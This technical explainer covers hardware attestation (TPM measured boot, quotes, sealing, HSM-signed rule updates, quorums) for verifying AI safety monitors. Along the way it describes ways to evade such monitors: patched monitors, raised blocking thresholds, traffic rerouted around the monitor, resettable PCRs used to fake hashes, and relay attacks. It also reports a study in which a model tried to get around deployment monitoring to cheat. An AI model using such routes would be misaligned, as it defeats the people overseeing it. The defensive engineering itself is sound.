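# Trusted platform modules and hardware security modules for verifying AI safety monitors

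## The monitoring components to be protected and the hardware that vouches for them

A safety monitor is software that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags, blocks or records them. Monitors range from short lists of forbidden commands to neural networks that score every message for signs of misuse. Engineers call a monitor a guardrail if it can block. Anyone with enough control of the computer running a monitor can edit it, switch it off or route traffic around it, and the AI system will usually go on working as before.

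Companies, customers and auditors can use security hardware much older than today's AI systems to check that the monitor on a remote server matches the approved version. The hardware cannot establish whether that version catches dangerous behaviour. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardised security processor, either a separate chip or firmware, that stores a record of the software a machine has loaded and signs reports of that record. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds an organisation's cryptographic keys and uses them to sign or decrypt data without releasing them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

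### The parts of a monitoring stack

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a Linux server. The agent is an AI model that proposes shell commands, file edits and network requests, which the server carries out. A monitor program on the same server checks each proposed action first. Its rule file lists the hosts that the agent may contact and the commands that need a person's approval, and sets a risk threshold of 0.80. A classifier, a small neural network whose weights are stored in a separate file, gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the monitor blocks any action that scores at or above the threshold. The monitor writes every decision to a log and alerts the security team when it blocks an action.

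AI laboratories run stacks of this general kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that flags attempts by a model to escape its test environment. It blocks the flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a model's whole trajectory, meaning the full course of its work on a task. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

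The monitor program is the obvious target for tampering. A patched copy could approve every action, or only those that contain a secret marker, and still write normal-looking log entries. The detection rules are easier to alter. Raising a blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 changes only two characters, and the monitor still runs, writes logs and blocks the crudest attempts. Adding a line to the list of permitted hosts could do as much damage. Altered classifier weights are harder to spot, because nobody can read several million numbers and see that the network now gives low scores to, say, attempts to copy passwords.

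The remaining parts can fail even when the program, the rules and the weights stay as approved. If someone reroutes traffic around the monitor, it has nothing to inspect. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) addresses this with a wrapper program that bundles the guardrail with its configuration and handles all of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. If the log silently drops the entry for an action the monitor flagged, investigators have no record of it. If the alarm channel has the wrong address, the monitor still blocks actions but nobody is notified, so the security team can't distinguish this failure from a period with nothing to block.

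### Who or what alters a monitor

In 2017, an outside attacker targeted the safety system at an industrial site in the Middle East. According to Cisco, hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a controller that checks whether the process stays within its operating limits and puts the plant into a safe state when it does not. The attacker gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used malware named TRITON to reprogram the site's controllers, according to a report by the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017). CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre's collection of cases, says the attacker aimed to stop the safety mechanisms from working properly in order to cause physical damage. The Washington Times (2017) reported that FireEye's Mandiant division had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the capability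 to cause damage and had shut the plant down inadvertently.

Some of the controllers entered a failed safe state during the reprogramming and shut down the process, which led the owner to investigate and exposed the attack. Setting the threshold to 0.99 in the example server's rule file would cause no such shutdown, because the file would still be valid and the monitor would load it without crashing.

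An insider or a dishonest operator needs no malware to tamper with a monitor. The operator has administrator rights, owns the machine and can open its case. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who is required by regulation to run a particular audited model. If the operator modifies the host to disable a safety filter, the agent's signed action records can still be well-formed and carry valid signatures, because the software stack the operator changed also writes and signs them. A customer who relies on those records would not learn of the change.

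Carelessness can disable a monitor as effectively as an attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated the 133 million chats. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later ran one of its models over every human turn from the period, and staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came neither from its own teams nor from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. A check on the classifier's weights alone could have passed for all eleven months, and a wider check would have caught the fault only if it covered the flag's value.

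In practice, checks also mostly find such mistakes. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how the company tested the software state of its data centre machines as of 2024. It attributes most failed checks to bugs in software rollouts, but allows that some might be malicious.

The newest source of alteration is the agent. A coding agent often has wide privileges on the machine where it works. If it can reach the monitor's files, it can edit them, perhaps just because the monitor keeps blocking its build. Anthropic reported that its own Claude models reached systems outside their authorised scope in 2026, but it did not describe any edits to a monitor's files. In an experiment that came closer to this, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, then tested it in simulations where another language model supplied the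 results of every tool call. The model repeatedly tried to get around deployment safety monitoring in order to cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

Each of these sources requires a different kind of check. A company that fears outside attackers or its own mistakes can run the check itself, because it wants an accurate result. A customer who doubts the operator needs a check that the operator cannot forge, even with physical access to the machine. An AI agent normally lacks physical access, so a key inside a chip is safer from the agent than from the operator, but the agent works at all hours and may have administrator rights.

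### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

All the checks start from a hash, or digest, which is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 gives the rule file an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. A measurement is a component's hash, recorded before the machine uses the component. The reference value is the measurement that the approved component should produce.

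A hash check is only as trustworthy as the environment in which the comparison runs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for AI agents that work across several organisations, compares the SHA-256 hash of an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) with the approved value and refuses to run the agent if they differ. In its simulation, the comparison runs inside the same process, without signatures, and does not cover the program files or the host. This is enough to catch a swapped prompt, but an intruder who controlled the process could also rewrite the comparison.

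Digital signatures let the comparison happen elsewhere. The signer holds a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. For a file *m* with hash H(*m*), the signer computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)),

and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed that hash. If the company's security team signs the rule file, an agent that edits the file breaks the signature and cannot make a new one without the private key. This is why the storage of private keys matters so much, and why organisations keep them in hardware.

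The verifier still has to know who the public key *pk* belongs to. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and a certificate chain links several of these, each signed with the key that the one before it certifies. In a scheme Google describes, a security chip's manufacturer certifies a key pair unique to that chip. This device key then certifies a second key, the alias key, which is specific to the chip's identity and its firmware. The chain includes the chip's serial number and a measurement of its firmware, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer's key can follow the chain to learn which chip signed a report and what firmware it was running.

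Signatures do not expire by themselves, so someone could record a genuine report on Monday, weaken the monitor on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. To prevent this, the party requesting the report sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the device signs its measurements together with the nonce. Sokolov tested this attack on a software emulation of a TPM, and the check rejected an old report when the nonce was new. The emulation tests the protocol, but not how well a real chip resists attack. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a nonce shows that the signature is recent, not that the measurements are. A device may sign a value today that it recorded months ago, when the machine started.

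The chain of checks must end at a root of trust, a component that people have to assume works correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. Birkholz and colleagues apply the term to components that produce no evidence about themselves, so someone else, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. On the example server, these would include the TPM and the first code that runs at power-on.

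### Authentic, unaltered and correct

Authentication, integrity and correctness are easily confused properties of a monitor. Authentication establishes who issued a component, integrity means it has not changed since, and correctness means it does its job. Any of them can hold without the others. A copy of the rule file from an unknown website has integrity if it matches the approved hash, even if nobody knows who posted it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the reverse case, an agent that presents valid identity credentials while running a compromised model. And if an engineer mistakenly types 0.99 instead of 0.80 in the rule file and the security team signs it, the file is authentic and unaltered, but the monitor lets dangerous actions through.

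Signatures and hardware address the first two properties, but checking correctness requires testing the monitor against the behaviour it is supposed to catch. Birkholz and colleagues briefly acknowledge this gap when they refer to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334 defines roles in remote attestation, in which a machine gives a remote party signed evidence of what software it has loaded. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but it is informational and not a standard. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence against reference values and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result and, by default, does not trust the attester.

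In the running example, the server is the attester. The verifier is a program on another machine, run by the security team or an outside auditor. The relying party could be the service that issues the agent's credentials for the company's code repository and withholds them until the verifier has confirmed the monitor and its rules. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. A reference value provider, here whoever builds the monitor, publishes the approved hashes.

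The server's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In what the RFC calls the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. The relying party doesn't need software that can read the evidence.

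RFC 9334 allows one organisation to fill several roles. This is harmless for a company guarding against intruders and its own mistakes, but it defeats the purpose when the operator is the suspect. An operator who runs the verifier can issue any result it likes, and one who supplies the reference values can approve a weakened rule file and then pass every check an honest verifier runs. Under the RFC, the part of the attester that takes measurements also has to be isolated from the part it measures, so that the measured software cannot forge evidence about itself. A monitor that hashes its own rule file and reports the hash does not meet that condition.

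### What a TPM, an HSM and a TEE each do

The three kinds of hardware meet different parts of the problem, and vendors' literature often mentions them in one breath.

| | Holds | Signs | Isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Keys that belong to one machine, and measurements of the software loaded on it | Reports of those measurements, together with the caller's nonce | Its own keys and records; the monitor and the agent run outside it |
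| HSM | An organisation's keys, such as the one that signs new versions of the monitor | Whatever an authorised person or program submits | The keys and the operations that use them |
| TEE | A program and its data while the program runs | Reports of what code the protected area loaded | The running program from other software, including the operating system |

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, ranks the TEE as the most powerful tool for audit and attestation, with the TPM as a complement that records how the host started and how it is configured. For the example server, the choice depends on which threat the company is worried about. An HSM in the company's release process can sign the rule file so that nobody on the server can pass off a different one as approved, but it will also sign a bad rule file if an authorised employee submits one. The TPM in the server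 can report which monitor and rule file the machine loaded, but it doesn't stop the agent from interfering with the monitor afterwards. Moving the monitor into a TEE would isolate it from the agent but make the system more complicated.

Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM does not collect measurements itself, so another component has to take them and send them to the chip. If that component skips the rule file, the TPM will sign an accurate report that omits the rule file.

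## How a trusted platform module measures and reports software

A TPM relies on the server's own software for its measurements, so a tampered program could send it a false measurement of itself. Measured boot avoids this by having each program measure the next one before starting it, so a tampered program's measurement is already recorded when the program first runs.

### From power-on to the kernel

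When the example server powers on, its processor first runs a small, fixed piece of firmware called the core root of trust for measurement, which a verifier has to take on trust. This code hashes the rest of the firmware, writes an entry in an event log, extends a PCR with the hash, and only then lets the rest run. The firmware then does the same for the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), and the bootloader does the same for the Linux kernel. By the time the kernel starts, the log has an entry for the kernel and for everything that controlled the machine before it.

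The event log is an ordinary list in the server's memory. Each entry describes a component and gives its hash and the number of the PCR that received it. The PCRs are inside the TPM, and software can extend them but cannot set them to a value of its choice.

The chain works only if the processor and the TPM start together. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standards, requires in its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) that every restart of the machine also reset the TPM, and it forbids resetting the TPM alone. If someone could clear the PCRs while a tampered system kept running, that system could send the TPM the hashes of approved components and build a record that showed no tampering.

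Many servers also contain a management controller, a separate small computer that administrators use to control the machine remotely. Under the specification, the controller must not prevent the TPM from recording and reporting the machine's true state. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting this requirement, and the boot measurements alone do not confirm that it did.

### The extension rule

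When software sends a digest to a PCR, the TPM computes

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || joins two strings end to end. Take a firmware image F, a bootloader B and a kernel K, with digests d_F = H(F), d_B = H(B) and d_K = H(K). Real machines spread such measurements over several PCRs, but a single register is enough to show the arithmetic. It starts at P₀, a string of zeros, and then changes three times:

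P₁ = H(P₀ || d_F)

P₂ = H(P₁ || d_B)

P₃ = H(P₂ || d_K) = H(H(H(P₀ || d_F) || d_B) || d_K)

P₃ is the same length as a single digest, but it depends on all three components and their order. If the kernel's digest were added before the bootloader's, the register would hold H(H(P₁ || d_K) || d_B), which in practice is a different value. Osborn and Challener (2013) say that a PCR represents a unique sequence of extensions, assuming the hash function is one-to-one. No hash function is strictly one-to-one, but the assumption is safe in practice for SHA-256.

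The order in which software loads matters to a verifier because earlier software can interfere with later software. An unknown driver that loaded before the kernel could have modified the kernel in memory, whereas a kernel that loaded first could have blocked the driver.

Now suppose that an attacker has replaced the bootloader with a tampered version, B\*. The genuine firmware measures B\* before starting it, so the register holds P₂\* = H(P₁ || d_B\*). B\* then controls the server and can send the TPM anything it likes. To hide its own presence, it would need a value x for which

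H(P₂\* || x) = P₃,

and with SHA-256 the search would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the server clears the register, but it also restarts the fixed firmware code, and the firmware measures B\* again.

B\* can still falsify every later measurement. For example, it could extend the register with the approved kernel's digest and then load a different kernel. A verifier that finds an unapproved entry in the log should therefore disregard all later entries.

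Some registers do not give this protection. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of the rules for TPMs in PCs, provides for at least 24 PCRs. Software cannot reset PCRs 0 to 15 without restarting the machine, but it can reset PCR 16, which is for debugging, and PCR 23, which is for applications. If PCR 23 held the monitor's hash, an agent with administrator rights could run a weakened monitor, reset PCR 23 and extend it with the approved monitor's hash.

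### Measured boot and secure boot

Under measured boot, the firmware records each component's hash and then starts it, even if the component is an attacker's bootloader. Secure boot checks each component's signature against a list of public keys held by the firmware, which refuses to start any component that no listed key has signed. Secure boot needs no remote verifier, but it gives a customer or auditor no evidence of what the machine started.

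Secure boot also accepts old signed software unless somebody has revoked it. An attacker could install a properly signed kernel from two years ago with a known security hole, and secure boot would start it. Measured boot would record the old kernel's hash, which the verifier would no longer have among its reference values. Wisehart (2026) notes in *Remote Attestation*, a practitioner's account, that measurement can also expose malicious drivers with valid signatures.

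Measured boot takes more work to maintain. Every firmware or kernel update changes a hash, and someone has to publish the new reference value before the servers restart. Wisehart calls measuring every boot stage on every host in an organisation "a tremendous undertaking", partly because it affects how the organisation builds and distributes its firmware and kernels.

Recording a component's signer as well as its hash reduces this work. The verifier can then accept any component from an approved signer and use the hash to reject versions that the signer has revoked. The example server should probably run secure boot and measured boot together, since secure boot keeps unsigned code from running and measured boot produces evidence for the verifier.

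### Late launch

A chain of measurements that begins at power-on has a static root of trust. The chain covers everything that has run since the last restart, including plug-in card firmware that the company may never have examined. The verifier needs a reference value for each item.

A dynamic root of trust, or late launch, begins a new chain of measurements while the machine is running. The operating system issues a special processor instruction. The processor then puts itself into a known state, measures a small program, sends the measurement to the TPM and starts the program. The verifier then has a much shorter chain to check. On the example server, this program might be a small hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems on one machine. The monitor could run in one operating system and the agent in another.

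The TPM uses localities to distinguish a real late launch from software that imitates one. Localities are separate address ranges for commands from different parts of the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's draft defines five, numbered 0 to 4, and usually associates Locality 4 with the processor's own microcode. PCR 17, the main register for late launch, holds all ones after an ordinary restart. Only a late launch through Locality 4 sets it to zero before extending it, so software that skipped the launch cannot produce the same value as a real one.

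The TPM cannot identify which component sent a command. It enforces the rules for each address range and depends on the processor and chipset to prevent ordinary software from accessing Locality 4. The verifier also has to trust any firmware that keeps running beneath the launched program.

### The endorsement key and the attestation key

A dishonest operator could write a program that imitates a TPM, generate a key pair for it and sign whatever PCR values the verifier would accept. The verifier therefore needs proof that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.

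Every TPM can derive an endorsement key (EK) from a secret seed unique to it. The private half never leaves the TPM, and the manufacturer can sign a certificate for the public half. The draft profile does not require manufacturers to install this certificate, so a buyer has to check for it. The EK is normally used for decryption. It also permanently identifies the TPM, so anyone who saw it in several places could link the machine's activities. The TPM creates a separate key, the attestation key (AK), to sign reports.

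The AK is a restricted key, which prevents forged reports. Every report the TPM generates begins with a fixed marker value. When software submits an outside message to be signed with the AK, the TPM first checks whether the message begins with that marker, and rejects it if it does. Without this check, an agent with administrator rights could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

A certificate authority, perhaps run by the company's security team, can tie a new AK to the EK through the following exchange:

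1. The server sends the authority its EK certificate and the public half of its AK.
2. The authority checks the manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate. It also checks that the AK's attributes mark it as a restricted key that cannot leave its TPM.
3. The authority picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only the TPM with the matching private EK can recover it. It binds the encrypted message to the AK's name, a hash of the AK's public half and attributes.
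4. The TPM decrypts the message, and releases the secret only if it has loaded a key with that name.
5. The server returns the secret, and the authority signs a certificate for the AK.

The imitation TPM fails because no manufacturer has certified its EK. An operator who pairs a real TPM's EK with a signing key made in software also fails, because the real TPM has no key with that name and does not release the secret.

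The operator could also run a weakened monitor on one server and forward the verifier's requests to a server next to it that runs the unmodified monitor. The AK certificate would still be valid, because it shows only that the key is in a genuine TPM, not which machine the TPM is in. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) points to platform certificates as the solution. With these, the machine's manufacturer vouches that a particular TPM belongs to a particular machine. The verifier still needs to know that the agent's traffic goes through that machine.

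The same document addresses the TPM's firmware version. A TPM with a known firmware flaw is still genuine, and its original EK certificate stays valid. Some TPMs have an additional EK limited to particular firmware. This EK's certificate gives the firmware version, so the verifier can reject a TPM with outdated firmware.

### A quote from request to verdict

With the AK certified, the company's verifier can ask the server for a quote:

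1. The verifier sends a nonce *n* and a list of the PCRs it wants.
2. The TPM joins the values of those PCRs and hashes them into a single value *c*. It builds a message *m* that contains the fixed marker, *n*, the list of PCRs and *c*, and signs it with the AK: σ = Sign(*sk*_AK, H(*m*)).
3. The server returns *m*, σ and its event log.
4. The verifier checks the AK's certificate and the signature, and confirms that *m* begins with the marker and contains the nonce it sent.
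5. The verifier replays the event log. It starts each register at its initial value, applies the extension rule to the log entries in order, hashes the final values together and compares the result with *c*.
6. The verifier compares each log entry with the reference values and issues its result.

The event log is unprotected on its way to the verifier. It needs no protection because, as the Trusted Computing Group stresses, the PCR values validate the log, and not the other way round. Suppose the server has loaded an altered kernel. If someone edits the log to show the approved kernel, the replay no longer produces *c*. If no one edits the log, the replay produces *c*, but the kernel's entry matches no reference value.

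A PCR value alone shows only whether there is a mismatch, but replaying the log also helps the security team find the cause. For example, the team can see that the firmware and bootloader are as approved but the kernel is last month's version, which probably points to a failed update rather than an attack.

The machine's manufacturer can supply reference values for the firmware in a reference integrity manifest, a signed version of the log that an approved machine should produce. If the company builds its own kernel, it has to publish the reference values for that kernel itself.

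The quote described here covers only the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel, so a server with a weakened rule file would still pass the check. Linux can continue the chain of measurements by hashing files as it loads them. Even then, an attack that changes only the memory of a running program does not change the PCRs. Wisehart leaves attacks that happen after boot to other security software on the host.

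### Sealing and signed policies

A quote is useful only if a remote party checks it and acts on the result, whereas sealing lets the TPM enforce a condition locally. The company encrypts a secret under a key that only the server's TPM holds and attaches a policy listing the required PCR values. When software on the server requests the secret, the TPM compares the current PCR values with the policy and decrypts the secret only if they match.

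The secret might be the key to the server's disk, in which case a server with an altered kernel cannot read its own data. It might also be the key the server uses to identify itself to other machines. Wisehart recommends sealing such a key to approved PCR values, so a host that restarts in a bad state loses access to the rest of the company's systems. The company could seal the agent's repository credentials in the same way.

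Sealing does not use the event log, so it can only succeed or fail. According to the Trusted Computing Group, this is why machines spread their measurements over so many PCRs. Attestation alone would need only a few, since the verifier reads the details in the log. For sealing, it helps to group components with a similar effect on security in the same PCR, so the company can tie a secret to the PCRs that matter and ignore the rest.

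When the company installs a new kernel, the PCR values change and the TPM withholds the secret, just as it would after an attack. If the secret is the disk key, a routine security patch can leave the server unable to start.

A signed policy avoids this. The company seals the secret to an approval key's public half, *pk*_A, instead of to fixed PCR values. Before each update, the holder of the private half works out the PCR values that the new kernel will produce and signs a policy containing them. The TPM releases the secret if two conditions hold:

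- Verify(*pk*_A, H(*policy*), σ_A) succeeds
- the current PCR values equal those in *policy*

The sealed secret stays the same through any number of updates. In Wisehart's account, the private approval key can stay either on the machine, which then has to vet its own updates, or with an outside authority. The outside authority is much safer on the example server, because an agent with administrator rights that could use the key could approve an altered kernel and keep its access.

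Old approvals remain valid, however, so someone who reinstalls an old kernel can present the policy signed for it, and the TPM will release the secret. The company can prevent this by tying each policy to a TPM counter that software can raise but not lower. Raising the counter after each update makes the older policies fail.

The TPM also cannot take back a secret it has released. If an attacker gains control of the server after a clean start, the disk key is already in memory.

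### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

TPMs of different kinds accept the same commands and produce quotes in the same format, but they require trust in different parties.

| | Where it runs | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | In a separate chip with its own processor and memory | The chip's manufacturer, and the connection between the chip and the rest of the machine |
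| Firmware TPM | In a protected part of the main processor chip | The processor's manufacturer and the firmware that isolates the protected part |
| Virtual TPM | In software on the host, which presents it to a virtual machine | The host's software, and whoever controls the host |

A discrete TPM shares no memory with the agent or the operating system, so a flaw in the main processor does not directly expose its keys. But its measurements travel over wires on the circuit board, where someone with physical access can interfere with them. Firmware TPMs don't have these exposed wires. Some run on a security processor inside the main chip. Others run on the main processor in a special mode, so their security depends on more of the system's firmware being free of flaws.

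Virtual TPMs matter for AI systems that run on rented cloud servers. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, can give a guest operating system an emulated TPM with the same interface as a hardware TPM, so the guest's software cannot distinguish the two through the interface. The verifier has to check who signed the EK certificate. If the cloud provider signed it, trusting the quote requires trusting the provider. This may be fine for a company that fears outside attackers or its own agent. But a virtual TPM on a host that the operator controls does little for a customer who suspects the operator, because the operator could read the TPM's keys or change its PCRs.

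### Post-quantum signatures

TPMs have so far signed quotes with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could break either one by calculating an AK's private key from its public key, and could then forge quotes without access to the TPM.

In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group announced version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification (listed as Version 185 on the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page), which adds two algorithms designed to resist quantum attacks. ML-DSA is a signature algorithm that attestation keys can use. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared secret, and endorsement keys can use it in the exchange that certifies an attestation key. Earlier TPM signatures worked from a digest, but ML-DSA signs the entire message, so the new version also adds commands for signing and verifying messages of any length.

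Quantum computers pose no immediate danger to live checks, because an attacker who gets one in the future cannot use it to answer a nonce sent today. The risk is greater for auditors who keep quotes as evidence for many years. Anyone who can eventually break the attestation key could fabricate a quote that appears to date from 2026, so the auditor would need independent proof of when each quote arrived.

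The specification describes what a TPM may do, and the separate PC Client profile sets out what a TPM in a PC must do. Version 1.07 of the profile makes both algorithms mandatory. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), a TPM must support ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87, the two stronger versions of ML-DSA. The errata also change an "or" to "and", because a manufacturer could have read the original wording as permission to support only the weakest version, ML-DSA-44.

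The December 2025 draft bars SHA-1, an older hash function, and requires SHA-256 and SHA-384 for PCRs. It still requires RSA and elliptic-curve keys, so companies can move to the new algorithms gradually. In the draft, an ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, about twelve times the 384 bytes of a 3,072-bit RSA signature. The profile therefore supports larger data transfers between the TPM and the machine, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* page.

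Most of this does not help with servers already in use, because TPMs built to earlier profiles were not required to include either algorithm. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* reports that not all TPMs on the market offer quantum-safe options, and that some are advertised with claims of "compliance" but lack the full capability. Neither the magazine nor the standards body says how many installed chips support the algorithms.

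The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) proposes definitions of two terms for buyers. A "PQC-ready" TPM meets profile 1.07 in full, while a "PQC-upgradable" one does not yet but can after a secure update in the field. The update's signature must resist quantum attack, or an attacker could forge it and install their own firmware. As of August 2026, the group was still revising its certification programme to cover the new profile, so buyers had to rely on manufacturers' claims. A PQC-ready TPM does not protect signatures elsewhere on the server, such as those that secure boot checks before it starts the kernel.

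## Signing monitors and detection rules with keys kept in hardware security modules

A TPM quote lets a verifier compare the software on a server with the approved version. Someone first has to approve a version and announce the decision in a form that nobody else can forge. A new kernel might need approval once a month, but detection rules can change several times a day as their developers respond to new attacks. A company can announce its approval of each new version by signing it with a key kept in an HSM.

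### From a new rule to a running monitor

Suppose the example server has version 41 of the rule file, which lets the agent contact a public file-sharing site. A tester finds that the agent can upload a password file there, so an engineer writes version 42, which removes the site from the list of permitted hosts. The new version then goes through these steps:

1. **Review.** A second engineer reads the change and runs the monitor on stored examples, to confirm that version 42 blocks the upload and still permits ordinary work.
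2. **Build.** A build server packs the reviewed files and writes a manifest *M*. The manifest contains the version number, an expiry date, and the hashes of the rule file, the classifier weights and the monitor's settings.
3. **Hash and signing request.** The build server computes H(*M*) and sends it to the company's signing service.
4. **Approval.** People who did not write the rule confirm the request with their own credentials.
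5. **Signature.** The HSM computes σ = Sign(*sk*_R, H(*M*)), where *sk*_R is the private key for rule updates, and returns σ.
6. **Distribution.** The company puts *M*, σ and the files on a download server. An intruder there can delete or withhold files but cannot produce a valid σ for different ones.
7. **Verification on the host.** The update program on the example server runs Verify(*pk*_R, H(*M*), σ), hashes each file and compares the results with *M*. If the version number and expiry date are also acceptable, it installs the update.

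The server must receive the public key *pk*_R separately from the rules, for example in the signed system image, or an attacker could replace both. The check in step 7 doesn't detect edits made after installation, so the server should hash the files again whenever the monitor loads them.

CNCF's *Secure Software Factory*, guidance from an industry foundation for cloud software, places signing in the build stage and verification in the stage after it. A signature therefore covers whatever the build produced, even if something went wrong earlier.

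### What the HSM prevents

The HSM generates *sk*_R internally and marks it as non-exportable, so no command will return it in readable form. Administrators can back it up only in encrypted form, usually to another HSM. If the key were in a file on the build server, an intruder could copy it and sign rule files elsewhere for years without the company noticing.

When the signing key is kept in an HSM, an intruder has to send a request to the company's own signing service for each forged update, unless the device itself has a flaw. The service can log or refuse each request. Once the company shuts the intruder out, the intruder can't sign any more updates, but those already signed remain valid until they expire or the company revokes them.

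The HSM will still sign a bad rule file, such as one that permits every host, if the request is acceptable. It receives only the file's 32-byte digest, so it can't check what the rules permit.

An honest approver might read version 42 on the screen and confirm the request while a compromised build server sends the HSM the digest of a different manifest. To prevent this, approvers can compute H(*M*) from the reviewed files on their own machines and compare it with the digest in the request.

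### Quorums and separation of duties

A company can require *m* of its *n* approvers to confirm each request, an arrangement called quorum approval. If an attacker controls each approver's credentials with independent probability *p*, the probability that the attacker controls a quorum is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With *p* = 5%, a rule of two out of five gives about 2.3%, and three out of five gives about 0.12%. The real figures are probably worse because the approvers' credentials are not independent. If all five people log in through the same identity service, an attacker who controls that service may have all five votes.

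A higher *m* also makes it easier to block or delay an urgent rule. With a three-out-of-five requirement, the company can still sign when two people are on holiday, but not when three are.

The HSM can enforce the quorum by requiring *m* smart cards or logins before it uses the key. Alternatively, each approver can have a separate key, and the host can require *m* valid signatures. The second method takes more work to manage, but it still enforces the quorum if someone compromises a single HSM, and it gives the host evidence of who approved the update.

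A quorum also needs separation of duties, so the author of a rule should not count towards its quorum. An HSM administrator should not be able to enrol new approvers alone, or the administrator could enrol enough accounts to outvote everyone else. Coding agents complicate this because a company may let them write rules and review each other's work. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same flaws, so they are a poor substitute for two independent reviewers.

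### Key ceremonies and audit logs

The quorum protects the key only if nobody copied it when it was created. Companies therefore create important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses. The participants check the HSM's serial number and firmware, have the HSM generate the key pair, and record the hash of the public key so that others can later confirm which key the ceremony produced.

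They also arrange the backup. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, splits the secret *s* that encrypts the backup among several people. For a rule of three out of five, the HSM picks random numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ and a large prime *q*, and computes

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² (mod *q*).

The five people receive the shares *f*(1) to *f*(5). Any three shares determine the curve and therefore *s* = *f*(0), but any two are equally consistent with every possible value of *s*.

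After the ceremony, the HSM's audit log should record each use of the key, with the time, the account and ideally the digest. An auditor can compare the log with the list of approved releases. If the HSM made nine signatures in a week with eight releases, the extra signature needs an explanation. The HSM should send its log entries directly to a system where the HSM's administrators cannot edit them.

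### FIPS 140-3 and the end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

Buyers can't easily test whether an HSM protects its keys, so they rely on certification. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs cryptographic operations. It has four levels:

| Level | Physical protection | Control of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; a software module can qualify | No authentication required |
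| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Operators log in to a role, such as administrator |
| 3 | Detection of opened covers, after which the module erases its keys | Each operator has an individual identity |
| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole module, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Each operator needs more than one kind of credential |

Level 3 suits quorum approval better than Level 2 because a Level 3 module can distinguish between individual administrators. At any level, the certificate covers the module but not the company's review process.

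The older FIPS 140-2 also had four levels. NIST, the US standards agency, allowed new systems to use modules with active FIPS 140-2 certificates until 21 September 2026, and scheduled the certificates to move to its Historical List after that date. The vendor Encryption Consulting says the deadline applied regardless of a module's level or certificate date. It also says that FIPS 140-3 added testing at the higher levels against non-invasive attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to infer its key.

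The FIPS 140-2 deadline mainly affects purchasing. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* explains that modules on the Historical List keep running, but federal agencies "should not include" them in new procurements. A defence contractor that relies on one may face questions in an audit. AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* likewise says the change does not automatically make existing deployments unusable.

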